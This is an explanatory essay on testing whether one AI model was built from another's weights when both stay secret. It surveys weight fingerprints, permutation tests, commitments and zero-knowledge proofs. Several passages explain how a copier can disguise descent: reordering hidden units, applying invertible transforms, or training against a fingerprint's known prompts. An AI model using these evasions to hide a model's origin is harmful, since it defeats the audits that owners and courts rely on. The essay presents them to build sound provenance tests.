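# Testing whether one AI model descends from another when both sets of weights stay secret

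## The problem: a claim of descent between two secret models

A test of model descent checks whether a developer built an AI model from an existing one or trained it from scratch. Researchers can do this fairly well when both models are public, by comparing their weights, the numbers that make up each model. But many of the models most worth stealing aren't public, and researchers can't make this comparison if neither owner will share the weights. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have worked on ways to compute with data that stay hidden. It is an open question whether a descent test can be run using those methods or a trusted intermediary.

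Suppose developer A says that developer B stole the weights of A's model, fine-tuned them and now sells the result as its own work. B says it trained its model from scratch. Both models are secret, and each company wants to win the argument without giving its model to the other.

### What counts as descent

A model's *weights* are the numbers, often many billions of them, that it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and the code that runs them has a working copy of the model. Training from scratch starts with random weights and adjusts them until the model performs well. *Fine-tuning* starts with weights from an earlier training run and adjusts those further, usually with far less data. Fine-tuning is much cheaper than training from scratch, which would be B's motive.

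B could also do other things with A's weights. *Pruning* cuts a model down by removing layers or units. Meta made its small Llama 3.2-3B from the larger Llama 3.1-8B in this way, and Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, worked out from the weights which layer of the big model each layer of the small one came from. *Merging* blends several models, number by number. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, give one common recipe, which in slightly changed notation is

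$$W = W_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i (W_i - W_0)$$

Here $W_0$ is a weight in a shared base model, $W_i$ is the same weight in the i-th fine-tuned version, and $\lambda_i$ is the share of that version's change from the base that goes into the merged model. If the base weight is 0.50, the weights in two fine-tuned versions are 0.54 and 0.48, and each $\lambda_i$ is one half, the merged weight is 0.51.

*Descent* covers all of these. B's model descends from A's if B started from A's weights, whatever B did to them afterwards. A's model is the *reference model* and B's is the *suspect model*.

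Even if B descends from A, it may not have been stolen, since B's developer might have had a licence. The two models' weights could also be similar without either model coming from the other, and without any wrongdoing, if both companies had fine-tuned the same open model. Zhu and colleagues list this common-ancestor case separately, and their tests reject only the hypothesis that the two models were trained from independent random starting weights.

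Definitions of descent differ on *distillation*, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers to a great many questions. This transfers no weights, so Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher, and Bin Adil and Aamir treat distillation as invisible to any examination of weights. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don’t have passports*, say that formal distillation creates a provenance link, but that training on text another model generated does not. The narrower definition, which excludes distillation, suits a test on weights better because it matches what such a test can detect. It also leaves out much of the current dispute. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports that OpenAI accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of distillation in September 2026, one of several accusations that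 American and Chinese parties exchanged that year. If distillation is all that happened, a comparison of weights would find nothing.

### Why hashes and outputs fall short

A and B could each publish a hash of their weights, but the hashes would match only if B had changed nothing. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and the same file always gives the same string. Under the widely used function SHA-256, "hello" gives a string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Changing one weight in a hundred billion alters the hash just as thoroughly, and ordinary fine-tuning changes far more than one. Cisco's scheme for classifying related models accordingly puts the "byte-equivalent copy" in its own category. A instead needs a *fingerprint*, a short summary of a model's weights that stays similar in its descendants.

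Another shortcut is to query the models without examining their weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic) describes a tester that needs only a model's answers. On more than 600 models it reached 90–95% precision and 80–90% recall, which means that 5–10% of the models it flagged were not descendants and that it missed 10–20% of the descendants. The largest of those models had 4 billion weights, far fewer than the models that rivals would dispute. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact statistical tests, but they rely on the accuser's training data, including the order in which it was used in training. A can run such a test in private, but would have to disclose at least some of that data to let an outsider check the result.

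Outputs also make it hard to tell a copy from a distilled model, which is trained to answer like its teacher. Comparing weights can distinguish the two. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) computed a score from weights alone, and on its benchmarks, which included the small language model GPT-2, every descendant scored above every independent or distilled model. The descendants included fine-tuned, pruned and quantized models (quantizing rounds the weights to save space). *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, says that evidence from weights is often harder to forge but typically requires more access to the model, and A and B refuse each other that access.

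### The deadlock

A can't prove the copying, and B can't disprove it, without revealing its own model. Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2022), in *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describe the same problem in trade-secret lawsuits. Plaintiffs may drop a valid claim to avoid disclosing the secrets needed to prove it, and defendants, who often have to disclose secrets to disprove a claim, may settle an invalid one. They repeat a story they couldn't confirm, that Coca-Cola settled a contract case after a judge ordered it to reveal secret ingredients, even though it may not have broken the contract.

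Courts can protect secrets with measures such as sealed records and protective orders, but litigants have violated protective orders before. Showing secrets to a neutral expert can also be risky. In a dispute between the ticket company StubHub and Calendar Research, both sides showed confidential business information to a neutral settlement expert. After the talks failed, StubHub tried to hire that expert as its own witness, but the court disqualified the expert. A leak of model weights would be even more harmful, because a copied file runs exactly as well as the original and nobody can undo the disclosure.

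When both sets of weights are public, the deadlock disappears, and comparing them sometimes settles the question of descent. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derived from Meta's Llama 2-70B. Another comparison led to a dispute. In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a comparison of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, both open to download. It took one simple statistic from each layer, the spread of certain weights, and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Huawei's lab replied that it had developed and trained the model independently, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025).

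Bin Adil and Aamir recount that people argued for days about the figure alone, until someone compared it with the range of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 found among unrelated models. The analysis then disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could repeat the calculation. So even with nothing to keep secret, the two sides had no procedure they had agreed on beforehand.

### Who holds the secret

How to test a claim without opening the files depends on which files are secret.

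Suppose only the suspect model is secret. Developer A publishes its weights and complains that developer B used them in breach of the licence. B has everything the test needs, so it can run the test alone and publish a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. Here, the proof would show that the agreed test, run on A's public weights and B's secret ones, found no descent.

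If instead B has published its weights and A's are secret, A can run the test and supply the proof. *ZKROWNN* (2023) applies this approach to a related problem, in which an owner proves that a neural network carries the owner's hidden watermark without revealing how the watermark works. In a descent test, however, A could download B's model, fine-tune it a little and present the result as the ancestor. Thakur and Khoury's score couldn't be used to detect this because it is symmetric, meaning it is the same whichever model is the parent. A would also need evidence that its model existed before B's.

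The dispute between A and B is harder than either of these because both models are secret. No one knows both inputs, so no one can write the proof alone. Bamberger and colleagues make this point about two secret formulas and turn to joint computation. In *secure two-party computation*, A and B exchange messages to compute a function of their secret inputs and learn only its output. The protocol replaces a trusted go-between who would take both secrets and reveal only the answer.

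The remaining option is a real go-between, which suits rivals who can agree on whom or what to trust. The go-between could be a person, an institution, or an *enclave*, a protected area of a chip that runs known code on data hidden from the machine's owner. The chip signs a statement, called an *attestation*, that identifies the code it is running.

### Fixing the file in advance

On any of these routes, B could prepare a harmless file and swap it in when the test begins. A *commitment*, a short published value that fixes a file without revealing it, prevents swaps after it is published. Bamberger and colleagues compare it to a locked box that B fills with the data and hands to A while keeping the key.

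For example, suppose B's secret is the digit 7. If B published the hash of 7 alone, it would be committed to the digit, but A could find it by hashing all ten digits and seeing which one matches. So B picks a long random string r and publishes the hash of r and 7 together. A can't guess r, so it learns nothing about the digit. This property is called *hiding*. If B later wanted to claim the digit was 4, it would need another string that, combined with 4, gives the same hash, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find one. This property is called *binding*. To open the commitment, B gives A both r and 7, and A recomputes the hash to check that it matches.

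The same method works for a whole file of weights, and with SHA-256 the published value is still only 32 bytes long. In a descent dispute, B would never reveal the file, but its proof would refer to the file committed to by that value.

Bamberger and colleagues distinguish two guarantees that people easily confuse. Mathematics can guarantee that the published value corresponds to only one file, but guaranteeing that B used the file the case is about takes social or legal means, such as an audit, existing records, a third party's word or the threat of punishment for perjury.

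### The argument

The case for settling such a dispute without revealing weights rests on five premises.

1. Some calculation on weights separates descended pairs from independent ones, even after the copier has tried to disguise the copy.
2. A and B can run that calculation with the inputs hidden, at a bearable cost.
3. The inputs are the models in dispute.
4. The output reveals tolerably little about either model.
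5. Both sides accept the procedure and act on the result.

If all five conditions hold, A and B can settle the claim of descent without revealing their weights. If any one fails, the others don't make up for it. For example, even a flawless cryptographic protocol can't settle the claim if A or B runs it on the wrong file.

B can disguise its model's descent simply by reordering the units within a neural network layer. As long as the weights leading in and out of each unit move with it, the model gives identical answers, but its weights no longer line up with A's. Zhu and colleagues note that this defeats their simpler tests. They built another test that first matches the units of the two models, but it doesn't guarantee exact error rates as the simpler tests do. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof exists for any such calculation, but Bamberger and colleagues warn that the general-purpose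 methods often need too much computing power.

Premises 4 and 5 are in tension. A protocol can hide everything except its output, and a precise similarity score reveals something about two secret models. A *threshold verdict* reveals less, because it is only a yes or no on whether the similarity passed an agreed limit. But people given only a "yes" have to trust whoever set the limit, and the Pangu dispute suggests that they want to see the score, and the background to judge it by, before they believe an accusation.

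The choice of limit also determines which party the errors hurt. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst failure of such a tool, so they set their limits to avoid one, even if that means missing some real descendants. B would presumably agree. A, who thinks its model was stolen, may want a lower limit, and the two would have to agree on one before either knows the score.

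## What a descent test computes from two sets of weights

Premise 1 needs a calculation whose result differs between descended pairs of models and independent ones. The simplest candidate treats each model as one long list of weights and measures how nearly the two lists point in the same direction. This is *cosine similarity*. For lists a and b,

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

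The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) score 1, since the second is double the first. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 0.96, and (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. Long lists of unrelated weights nearly always score close to 0, because the positive and negative products cancel.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *HuRef*, tried this on LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights. Ten models fine-tuned from it all scored above 0.995, although some had been trained to handle a new language or images. Four separately trained models of the same size scored between 0.003 and 0.015. One of those was Meta's own Llama 2-7B, so a shared developer and size are not enough to produce a high score.

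The direction of a model's weights changes less as training goes on. Zeng and colleagues trained a small model from scratch and compared versions saved 50,000 steps apart. Cosine similarity was 0.56 between the first two versions and 0.94 between the last two. It should therefore detect descent more reliably when a thief took a finished model than when the thief took an early version and did most of the training.

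They also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B while deliberately pushing its weights away from their original direction. When the cosine had dropped to 0.97, the average score on a set of standard benchmarks had fallen from about 62 to 40, and at 0.87 the model was close to guessing. This damage seems to make the method a poor way for B to hide descent from A, but B can reorder the hidden units much more easily and without losing accuracy.

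### Why reordering defeats it

An example network has one input, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by its incoming weight and replaces a negative result with 0. The output is the sum of the units' values, each multiplied by that unit's outgoing weight. One unit has incoming and outgoing weights of 3, and the other has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of −1. For an input of 2, the units' values are 6 and 2, and the output is 3 × 6 − 1 × 2 = 16.

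If we now swap the units, moving each one's weights along with it, they hold 2 and 6, and the output is still −1 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 16. The output for every other input is also unchanged. But the list of weights, with the incoming ones first, has changed from (3, 1, 3, −1) to (1, 3, −1, 3). The cosine of those lists is (3 + 3 − 3 − 3)/20 = 0, the score of two unrelated models.

The same thing happens at full size. When Tang, Wu and colleagues reordered everything they could in Llama 3.1-8B without changing what it computes, its cosine similarity with the original fell to 0.04 (*From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, 2026).

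Multiplying each unit's incoming weight by its outgoing weight and adding the products solves this problem in the little network. The sum is 3 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 8 before the swap and 1 × (−1) + 3 × 3 = 8 after it, because the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum.

### HuRef's invariant terms

HuRef applies this idea to the transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a list of numbers called its *embedding*. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which is a larger version of the small network above. The attention part uses four tables of weights (query, key, value and output), written $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. In the feed-forward part, $W_1$ holds the weights into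 the hidden units and $W_2$ holds the weights out of them.

Let X be a table with the embeddings of some chosen tokens, one per row. Zeng and colleagues compute three terms for a layer:

$$M_a = X W_Q W_K^{T} X^{T},\qquad M_b = X W_V W_O X^{T},\qquad M_f = X W_1 W_2 X^{T}$$

The raised T means the rows and columns are swapped. The first term is roughly the table of attention scores the layer would produce if it took the chosen tokens' embeddings directly as input.

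A matrix P, with a single 1 in each row and column and 0s elsewhere, can represent a shuffle of the hidden units. Multiplying by P applies the shuffle, and multiplying by its inverse $P^{-1}$ undoes it. If B shuffles the units, $W_1$ becomes $W_1P$ and $W_2$ becomes $P^{-1}W_2$. Their product is $W_1PP^{-1}W_2 = W_1W_2$, so the reordering cancels.

B can also shuffle the positions inside every embedding, as long as all the layers follow suit. Call that shuffle E. Then X becomes XE, $W_1$ becomes $E^{-1}W_1P$, and $W_2$ becomes $P^{-1}W_2E$. For a shuffle, exchanging rows and columns gives the inverse, so the third term becomes

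$$(XE)(E^{-1}W_1P)(P^{-1}W_2E)(E^{-1}X^{T}) = X W_1 W_2 X^{T}$$

This is why the embeddings are at both ends. B's attention tables can be changed in more ways than shuffling, since any invertible matrix can be applied to the query table if its inverse is applied to the key table, and likewise for value and output. The matrix and its inverse cancel, just as the shuffling does.

Zeng and colleagues use only the last two layers and the 4,096 rarest tokens that occur in a large body of text, reasoning that later training affects those tokens least. Each model, whatever its size, then yields six tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. The score is the cosine similarity between two models' tables.

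A perfect match scores 100 on their scale. Fourteen offspring of seven base models averaged 99.56 against their own base. The average was 0.38 across 28 models that they counted as independently trained, which had between 774 million and 180 billion weights. That average includes an outlier of 46.29 between OPT-6.7B and OPT-30B, two sizes of one model family.

After extensive further training in a second language, BiLLa scored 82.56 against LLaMA-7B, the lowest of any LLaMA-7B descendant tested. BiLLa and another descendant, Chinese-Alpaca, scored only 75.60 against each other. On these models, any limit from 50 to 75 would have produced no errors.

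Zeng and colleagues also picked the highest-scoring of 18 possible bases for each of 51 offspring models, and all 51 picks were correct. This is an easier problem than A's and B's because the true ancestor was always on the list.

HuRef then turns the terms into a picture of a dog, and related models get similar pictures. It attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the picture came from the committed weights. When 72 people matched offspring models to their base models by eye, they chose correctly 94.74% of the time.

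Zhu and colleagues found rearrangements that leave a model's design and output unchanged but evade HuRef's terms. Zeng and colleagues' analysis doesn't cover these, although they write that it covers every rearrangement of this kind.

### A p-value that is exact

Every score so far needs a limit, and somebody has to choose it by looking at other models. Zhu and colleagues found a way to do without one. Their starting point, or *null hypothesis*, is that the two models' weights are statistically independent, which is true if each developer began from its own random weights:

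$$H_0:\ \theta_A \perp \theta_B$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the two sets of weights. Only the starting weights are treated as random, so two models trained on identical data from different random starts count as independent.

The test uses reordering, which made cosine similarity fail. A's developer began with random weights, in which the hidden units were numbered arbitrarily. Starting weights with units 1 and 7 swapped were just as likely, and ordinary training would have turned them into the same model with those units swapped. So every reordered copy of A is exactly as likely as A itself. If B is unrelated to A, there's no reason for B to resemble A more than it resembles the copies.

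A *p-value* is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. To get one, the tester makes T randomly reordered copies of A, scores B against each copy and against the real A, and counts the copies that beat the real one. If k copies do, then

$$p = \frac{1+k}{T+1}$$

Suppose T is 99. If the real A scores higher than every copy, p is 1/100, or 0.01. If four copies score higher than the real A, p is 5/100, or 0.05. When B is independent of A, the real A is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, with ties broken at random, so it comes first exactly 1% of the time. The tester needs no background set of unrelated models and can use any similarity measure. A poor measure makes the test miss descendants, but it can't raise the rate of false accusations.

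The permutation test can make use of measures that had looked useless. Earlier researchers had dismissed the plain distance between two models' weights because some descendants were further from their parents than unrelated models were. When Zhu and colleagues used the same distance in the permutation test, it correctly identified every pair as related or unrelated.

The guarantee on the test's false-positive rate assumes that A's training treated all hidden units alike, as standard methods do, but assumes nothing about how B was trained. In a dispute where both models are secret, B's developer would have to trust that A's training met this condition. If B's developer shuffled the hidden units after copying A, the guarantee still holds, but the test will probably miss the copy.

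With 99 copies, p can't go below 0.01, which is weak evidence for an accusation of theft. In a survey of 141 independent pairs, one or two would get that result by chance. Reaching a p-value of one in a million would take 999,999 copies, with a full comparison for each.

### Matching units

Zhu and colleagues therefore built a faster test. For one layer, it takes the weights leading into each hidden unit and computes the cosine between every unit of A and every unit of B. It then pairs the units off so that the total similarity is as high as possible, which is a standard problem with known algorithms. In a descendant, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. *Spearman's rank correlation* measures how close the pairing comes to that. With h units, and $d_i$ the gap between unit i's number and its partner's,

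$$r = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

Suppose a layer has five units and the pairing gets the first three right but swaps the last two. The gaps are 0, 0, 0, 1 and −1, so r is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, which a standard formula converts to a p-value of about 0.02. A layer of Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 units, and at that size even a modest correlation is practically impossible by chance. The p-values of different layers are independent, so the tester can combine them into a single, smaller one.

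Zhu and colleagues ran these tests on all 210 pairs of 21 public models that share Llama-7B's architecture. For each of the 69 pairs of related models, the matching test gave a p-value below the smallest number their software could represent, about 10^-308. For the other 141 pairs, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be when models are unrelated.

One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2 through another fine-tuned model. It had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2's own training used. A copier who did that much additional training would have spent a good part of the cost of training a model from scratch and still not have hidden the ancestry.

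The matching test still fails if B shuffles its units. Suppose A's units 1, 2 and 3 have become B's units 3, 1 and 2. The pairing is then (3, 1, 2), and its correlation with (1, 2, 3) is −0.5, which suggests no relationship.

The robust version compares two pairings. In most current language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, called *gate* and *up*, and its value is the product of the two results. Anyone who moves a unit has to move both sets, or the model breaks. So the tester runs the same text through both models, pairs their units once by gate values and once by up values, and measures how well the two pairings agree. In the example, both pairings are (3, 1, 2), so the correlation is 1.

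The robust test's output behaves like a p-value but isn't guaranteed to be one, because nobody has proved that the two pairings are unrelated whenever the models are unrelated. On the 141 independent pairs of models, the values were close to evenly spread, and on the related pairs they were again below 10^-308. Zhu and colleagues also retrained each of the 32 feed-forward blocks of one Llama 2 descendant from scratch, one at a time, and the largest value the test then gave was still only about 10^-26.

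They also tried to produce a false alarm by training two models on the same data with the same method but different random starts. At four points in training, the robust test gave p-values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. The last would count as descent under a limit of 0.05, but not under any limit strict enough to support an accusation.

Premise 1 looks sound for models that have been modified in ordinary ways. The evidence that it also holds for deliberately disguised models is experimental, and Zhu and colleagues say they can't list every change that leaves a model's output intact.

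### Fingerprints from 2026

A descent test can save computation by comparing a sample of the weights instead of all of them. Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA takes 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each table. It chooses their positions by a fixed rule, so it reads the same positions in any two models of the same shape. The cosine between the two samples then estimates the cosine between the full tables. With about half a million weights per table, the sampling error for unrelated models should be only around 0.001. A heavily rounded copy of the model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

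The tool adds other signals, among them *singular values*, which describe how strongly a table of weights stretches its inputs and don't change under reordering. It combines all the signals into a probability and reports descent at 0.90 or above. All 13 real descendants passed, with a lowest score of 0.943. None of the 107 unrelated pairs passed, and their highest score was 0.660. Bin Adil and Aamir ask readers to take this as "no errors at this scale", a fair caution because zero errors in 107 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 3%. They also concede that direct weight comparisons fail under deliberate rearrangement, so the test must then rely on the singular values.

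Other methods run both models on the same prompts and compare what happens inside them. These methods still need the weights, but depend less on how the weights are arranged. *ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of sentences that differ by one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". It records how attention shifts in each part of the model when the word changes, then uses *centered kernel alignment* (CKA) to measure whether the same prompts resemble each other in both models. The paper reports scores above 0.98 for descendants and below 0.22 for unrelated models.

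Tang and colleagues retested the method and got very different results. Unrelated pairs averaged 0.751, and with a cutoff of 0.5 the method classified only 28.6% of them as unrelated. They were promoting a competing method, but anyone can check their explanation. CKA comes out high even for random numbers when each model supplies many more measurements than there are prompts. Two unrelated tables of random numbers, with 200 rows and 8,192 columns, scored 0.976 before a correction and 0.001 after it.

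Even with the correction, CKA is not reliable evidence of descent. Tang and colleagues applied it to the internal states of seven unrelated trained models, and the pairs scored between 0.61 and 0.80. The same designs with random weights mostly scored between 0.31 and 0.54. So training itself seems to make models' internal states more alike, presumably because the models learn from similar text. A fingerprint based on what a model has learned is therefore liable to wrongly flag a rival's model that learned the same things without copying.

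Some of the disagreement about AttnDiff comes from the choice of limit. In Zhang and colleagues' own larger trial, the test identified all 36 descendants at a limit of 0.25 but wrongly flagged 8 of 33 unrelated models. At 0.9, it flagged none of the unrelated models but missed 8 descendants.

Tang and colleagues' own method, TrFP, measures how far each layer moves the model's internal state. For each of 200 prompts and each layer, it records three numbers: the size of the move relative to the state before it, the change in that figure since the previous layer, and the total distance from the start. All three depend only on the lengths of vectors, which don't change when the entries are reordered. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5. On 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, TrFP made no errors with a threshold of 0.5.

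In the same trial, plain cosine similarity detected 91.7% of the related pairs it could compare, and HuRef's terms detected 93.9%. Neither flagged an unrelated pair as related. But both of these older fingerprints can give a descendant a score near 0, where 1 is a perfect match. Llemma scored 0.51 against Llama 2 on plain cosine but 0.016 on HuRef's terms. Zhang and colleagues report 0.51 for HuRef's terms on the same pair, so the two groups must have implemented them differently. Models pruned from Llama 2 scored about 0.03 or lower on plain cosine in both groups' tests.

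TrFP's results are impressive, but they come from a single evaluation by its inventors, and the method gives no exact error rate. It also depends on prompts that the copier doesn't know. Tang and colleagues found that a copier who knows the prompts can train the model to lower its score, while one who knows only the method couldn't get the score below the limit. Neither A nor B could safely let the other pick the prompts, so they would need to draw them at random after both models were fixed.

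### Hard cases

FuseLLM-7B shows that weight tests don't count distillation as descent. It started from Llama 2-7B and learned from the outputs of two other models, OpenLLaMA and MPT. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, its cosine similarity was 0.9997 with Llama 2, 0.02 with OpenLLaMA and 0 with MPT. AttnDiff gave 0.80 and 0.79 for the two teachers, but this is weak evidence that their teaching left a trace, because Tang and colleagues found an average of 0.75 between unrelated models.

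A model labeled "distilled" may also contain some of its teacher's weights. Zhu and colleagues list DistilGPT2, a small model distilled from GPT-2, as dependent on GPT-2, and their robust test gave a p-value of about 10^-63. They treat pure distillation as independent, so some of GPT-2's weights must have gone into DistilGPT2. If B says it only distilled A's model, a weight test can check that claim.

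If A and B both fine-tuned Llama 2, every test described so far would report a relationship between their models, even though neither model descends from the other. HuRef reports a score of 99.38 between Alpaca and Vicuna, two separate descendants of LLaMA-7B.

When the common ancestor is public, the parties can subtract its weights before computing the cosine. Suppose the base model has two weights, (10, 10), A's version is (11, 10), and B's is (10, 11). The cosine of the two versions is 220/221, or 0.995. Their changes from the base are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine of 0. If B had instead continued from A's version and reached (11, 11), its change from the base would be (1, 1), and the cosine with A's change would be 0.71.

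Bin Adil and Aamir do something similar to recover the recipes of merged models. For one merge whose creator had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, they estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 from samples alone. When they tested a model against its true parent and two decoys, the calculation attributed the model entirely to the parent. The approach relies on separate fine-tunings changing the weights in nearly unrelated directions, but two of the three models in that merge had changes that correlated at 0.987. The approach also requires subtracting the ancestor's weights, which isn't possible if A and B started from an ancestor that neither will name.

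A single score for a whole model can hide a copied part, so Zhu and colleagues also test parts separately. StripedHyena-Nous-7B took some of its layers from Mistral-7B. In the first layer, the query weights gave a p-value of about 10^-190, while two of the feed-forward weight matrices gave 0.52 and 0.72, which is consistent with unrelated weights.

To trace the layers of Llama 3.2-3B back to Llama 3.1-8B, one study tested each of the smaller model's 28 layers against each of the larger model's 32, for a total of 896 tests. With a p-value threshold of 0.0001, chance alone would produce about 0.09 false matches on average. Layers 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the larger model had no counterpart in the smaller one, so Meta appears to have removed every sixth layer, starting with layer 11.

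A descendant can also have more layers than its ancestor. SOLAR-10.7B extends a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and modelDNA reported no match and a difference in layer counts. Even with a perfect test for copied parts, A and B would still have to agree on how much copying counts as descent, since B might have taken only the embeddings.

HonestAGI's claim that Huawei's Pangu model came from Alibaba's Qwen rested on much less information than any of these tests use. HonestAGI calculated the standard deviation of each layer's attention weights, which gives one curve per model, and correlated the two curves. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, who use the same statistic as one of their signals, HonestAGI's own background figures put derived pairs above 0.9. The correlation between Pangu and Qwen was 0.927, slightly above that level.

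Unrelated models score 0.3 to 0.7 on this statistic but about 0 when their weights are compared directly, so a good part of any score reflects what language models have in common. The group that made the accusation also supplied the background scores, and the 0.927 came with no error rate. The two models couldn't be compared weight by weight in full, because Pangu Pro MoE splits its feed-forward layers among many "experts" and Qwen2.5-14B doesn't. Zhu and colleagues' robust test has an extension for models of different designs, where the tester first trains a standard block to imitate each unusual one. The 0.927 was a good reason to run a test like that, but neither it nor Huawei's denial was enough to settle the claim.

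### What each test needs

The test A and B choose determines what they would have to compute on hidden inputs. Some tests only require multiplying and adding weights, while others require solving a pairing problem or running both models on text.

| Test | Input from each model | Operations | Withstands reordering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | All weights, in matching shapes | Multiplication, addition, square roots, one division | No |
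| HuRef's terms | Embeddings of 4,096 rare tokens; weights of the last two layers | Matrix multiplication, then cosine | Yes |
| Permutation test (Zhu and colleagues) | All weights, in matching shapes | Reordering one model 99 times or more; a distance each time; ranking | No |
| Matching test (Zhu and colleagues) | One table of weights per layer | Cosine for every pair of units; optimal pairing; rank correlation | No |
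| Robust matching test (Zhu and colleagues) | Gate and up values on shared text | Running both models; two optimal pairings per layer; rank correlation | Yes |
| modelDNA | About half a million sampled weights per table; some small tables in full | Standard deviations, correlations, cosines, singular values, a probability formula | Only the singular values |
| AttnDiff | Attention patterns on 60 pairs of prompts | Running both models; subtraction; singular values; CKA | Yes |
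| TrFP | Internal states on 200 private prompts | Running both models; lengths, averages, cosine | Yes |

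## Zero-knowledge proofs over committed weights

When A's model is public and B's is secret, B can compute the score alone. But if B announces a score of 0.01, A has no reason to believe it. B has to prove, without showing A the file, that it ran the agreed calculation on the file it committed to.

### What a proof guarantees

In a zero-knowledge proof, a *prover* convinces a *verifier* that a statement is true. The secret data that make it true are called the *witness*, and the prover must hold all of them. Here B is the prover and A is the verifier. The witness is B's weights plus the random string B used in its commitment. If C is the calculation, x the public inputs (A's weights and B's commitment), w the witness and y the result, B has to prove that it knows a w for which

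$$C(x,w)=y$$

A zero-knowledge proof system needs three properties. *Completeness* means that a prover with a valid witness convinces the verifier. *Soundness* means that a prover without one fails, except with negligible probability. *Zero knowledge* means that the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. Cryptographers establish zero knowledge by showing that someone without the witness could have produced a record of the exchange that looks the same as the real one, so the real record can't reveal anything about the witness.

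A small protocol has all three properties. B knows a secret number w, here 7, and everyone knows that $2^w$ leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. B picks a random number, say 4, and sends A the remainder of $2^4$, which is 16. A replies with a random challenge between 0 and 10, say 3. B computes 4 + 3 × 7 = 25 and sends 3, the remainder when 25 is divided by 11, because the remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here. A then checks that $2^3$ and $16 \times 13^3$ leave the same remainder when divided by 23, and both leave 8.

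Without the secret, B could prepare a correct answer to only one of the 11 challenges, so A would catch it 10 times out of 11. Real systems use numbers so large that a lucky guess almost never happens. A also learns nothing about the 7 from the exchange, because anyone could produce the record "16, 3, 3" without knowing the secret, by choosing the challenge and the answer first and then working out which opening number fits them.

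B can produce the proof without A present by using a hash of its own opening message as the challenge. B can't predict this hash before fixing the message. This method, the *Fiat–Shamir heuristic*, turns the exchange into a single file that anyone can check, so a court and several experts can all verify the same claim.

A descent test is a much bigger computation, but software can break it down into additions and multiplications of whole numbers, which general proof systems can handle. Weights are fractions, so the prover first multiplies them by a large constant and drops any digits left after the decimal point.

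### Why the commitment has to come first

ZKROWNN, a 2023 scheme for watermarked networks, is a forerunner of proofs over committed weights. It keeps the watermark secret, but the disputed network is public. The owner trains the original network so that certain secret inputs produce a particular pattern of activity in one layer. Multiplying that pattern by a secret table of numbers gives a secret 32-bit string. To claim the disputed network, the owner proves in zero knowledge that the same inputs and table extract the same string from it.

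For a network that recognizes handwritten digits and has fewer than 700,000 weights, the proof was 127 bytes long and took 29 milliseconds to check. But in *ZKROWNN*'s algorithm, the inputs, the table and the bits are all private, and nothing fixes them in advance. Anyone could feed arbitrary inputs to any public network, multiply by an arbitrary table, call the resulting 32 bits a watermark, and produce a valid proof, because the statement being proved would be true.

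ZKROWNN avoids the problem by assuming that the prover follows the protocol honestly, but A and B can't assume that about each other. The owner could solve it by publishing a commitment to the inputs, table and bits before the disputed network exists. An unrelated network would then match all 32 bits by chance about once in 4 billion tries.

ZKROWNN's proof system, Groth16, also requires somebody to generate a pair of keys for each new calculation. Anyone who keeps the random numbers used to generate the keys can forge proofs, so the prover must not generate them alone. Newer systems avoid this step. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) uses one of them to prove that a committed version of the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-V3 produced a given output.

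### HuRef's protocol

HuRef, whose invariant terms withstand simple reordering, has the developer commit before anything else. Zeng and colleagues describe the following steps:

1. The developer draws a random number t and publishes a commitment to its whole model and to X, the table of embeddings for the 4,096 rare tokens.
2. The developer computes the six tables of invariant terms from its last two layers. A small neural network, the same one for every developer, condenses the tables into 512 numbers, and an image generator turns those into the picture that serves as the fingerprint.
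3. The developer publishes the picture with a proof of three things: that it knows a model, an X and a t that match the commitment, that the terms come from the last two layers of that model, and that the picture comes from those terms.
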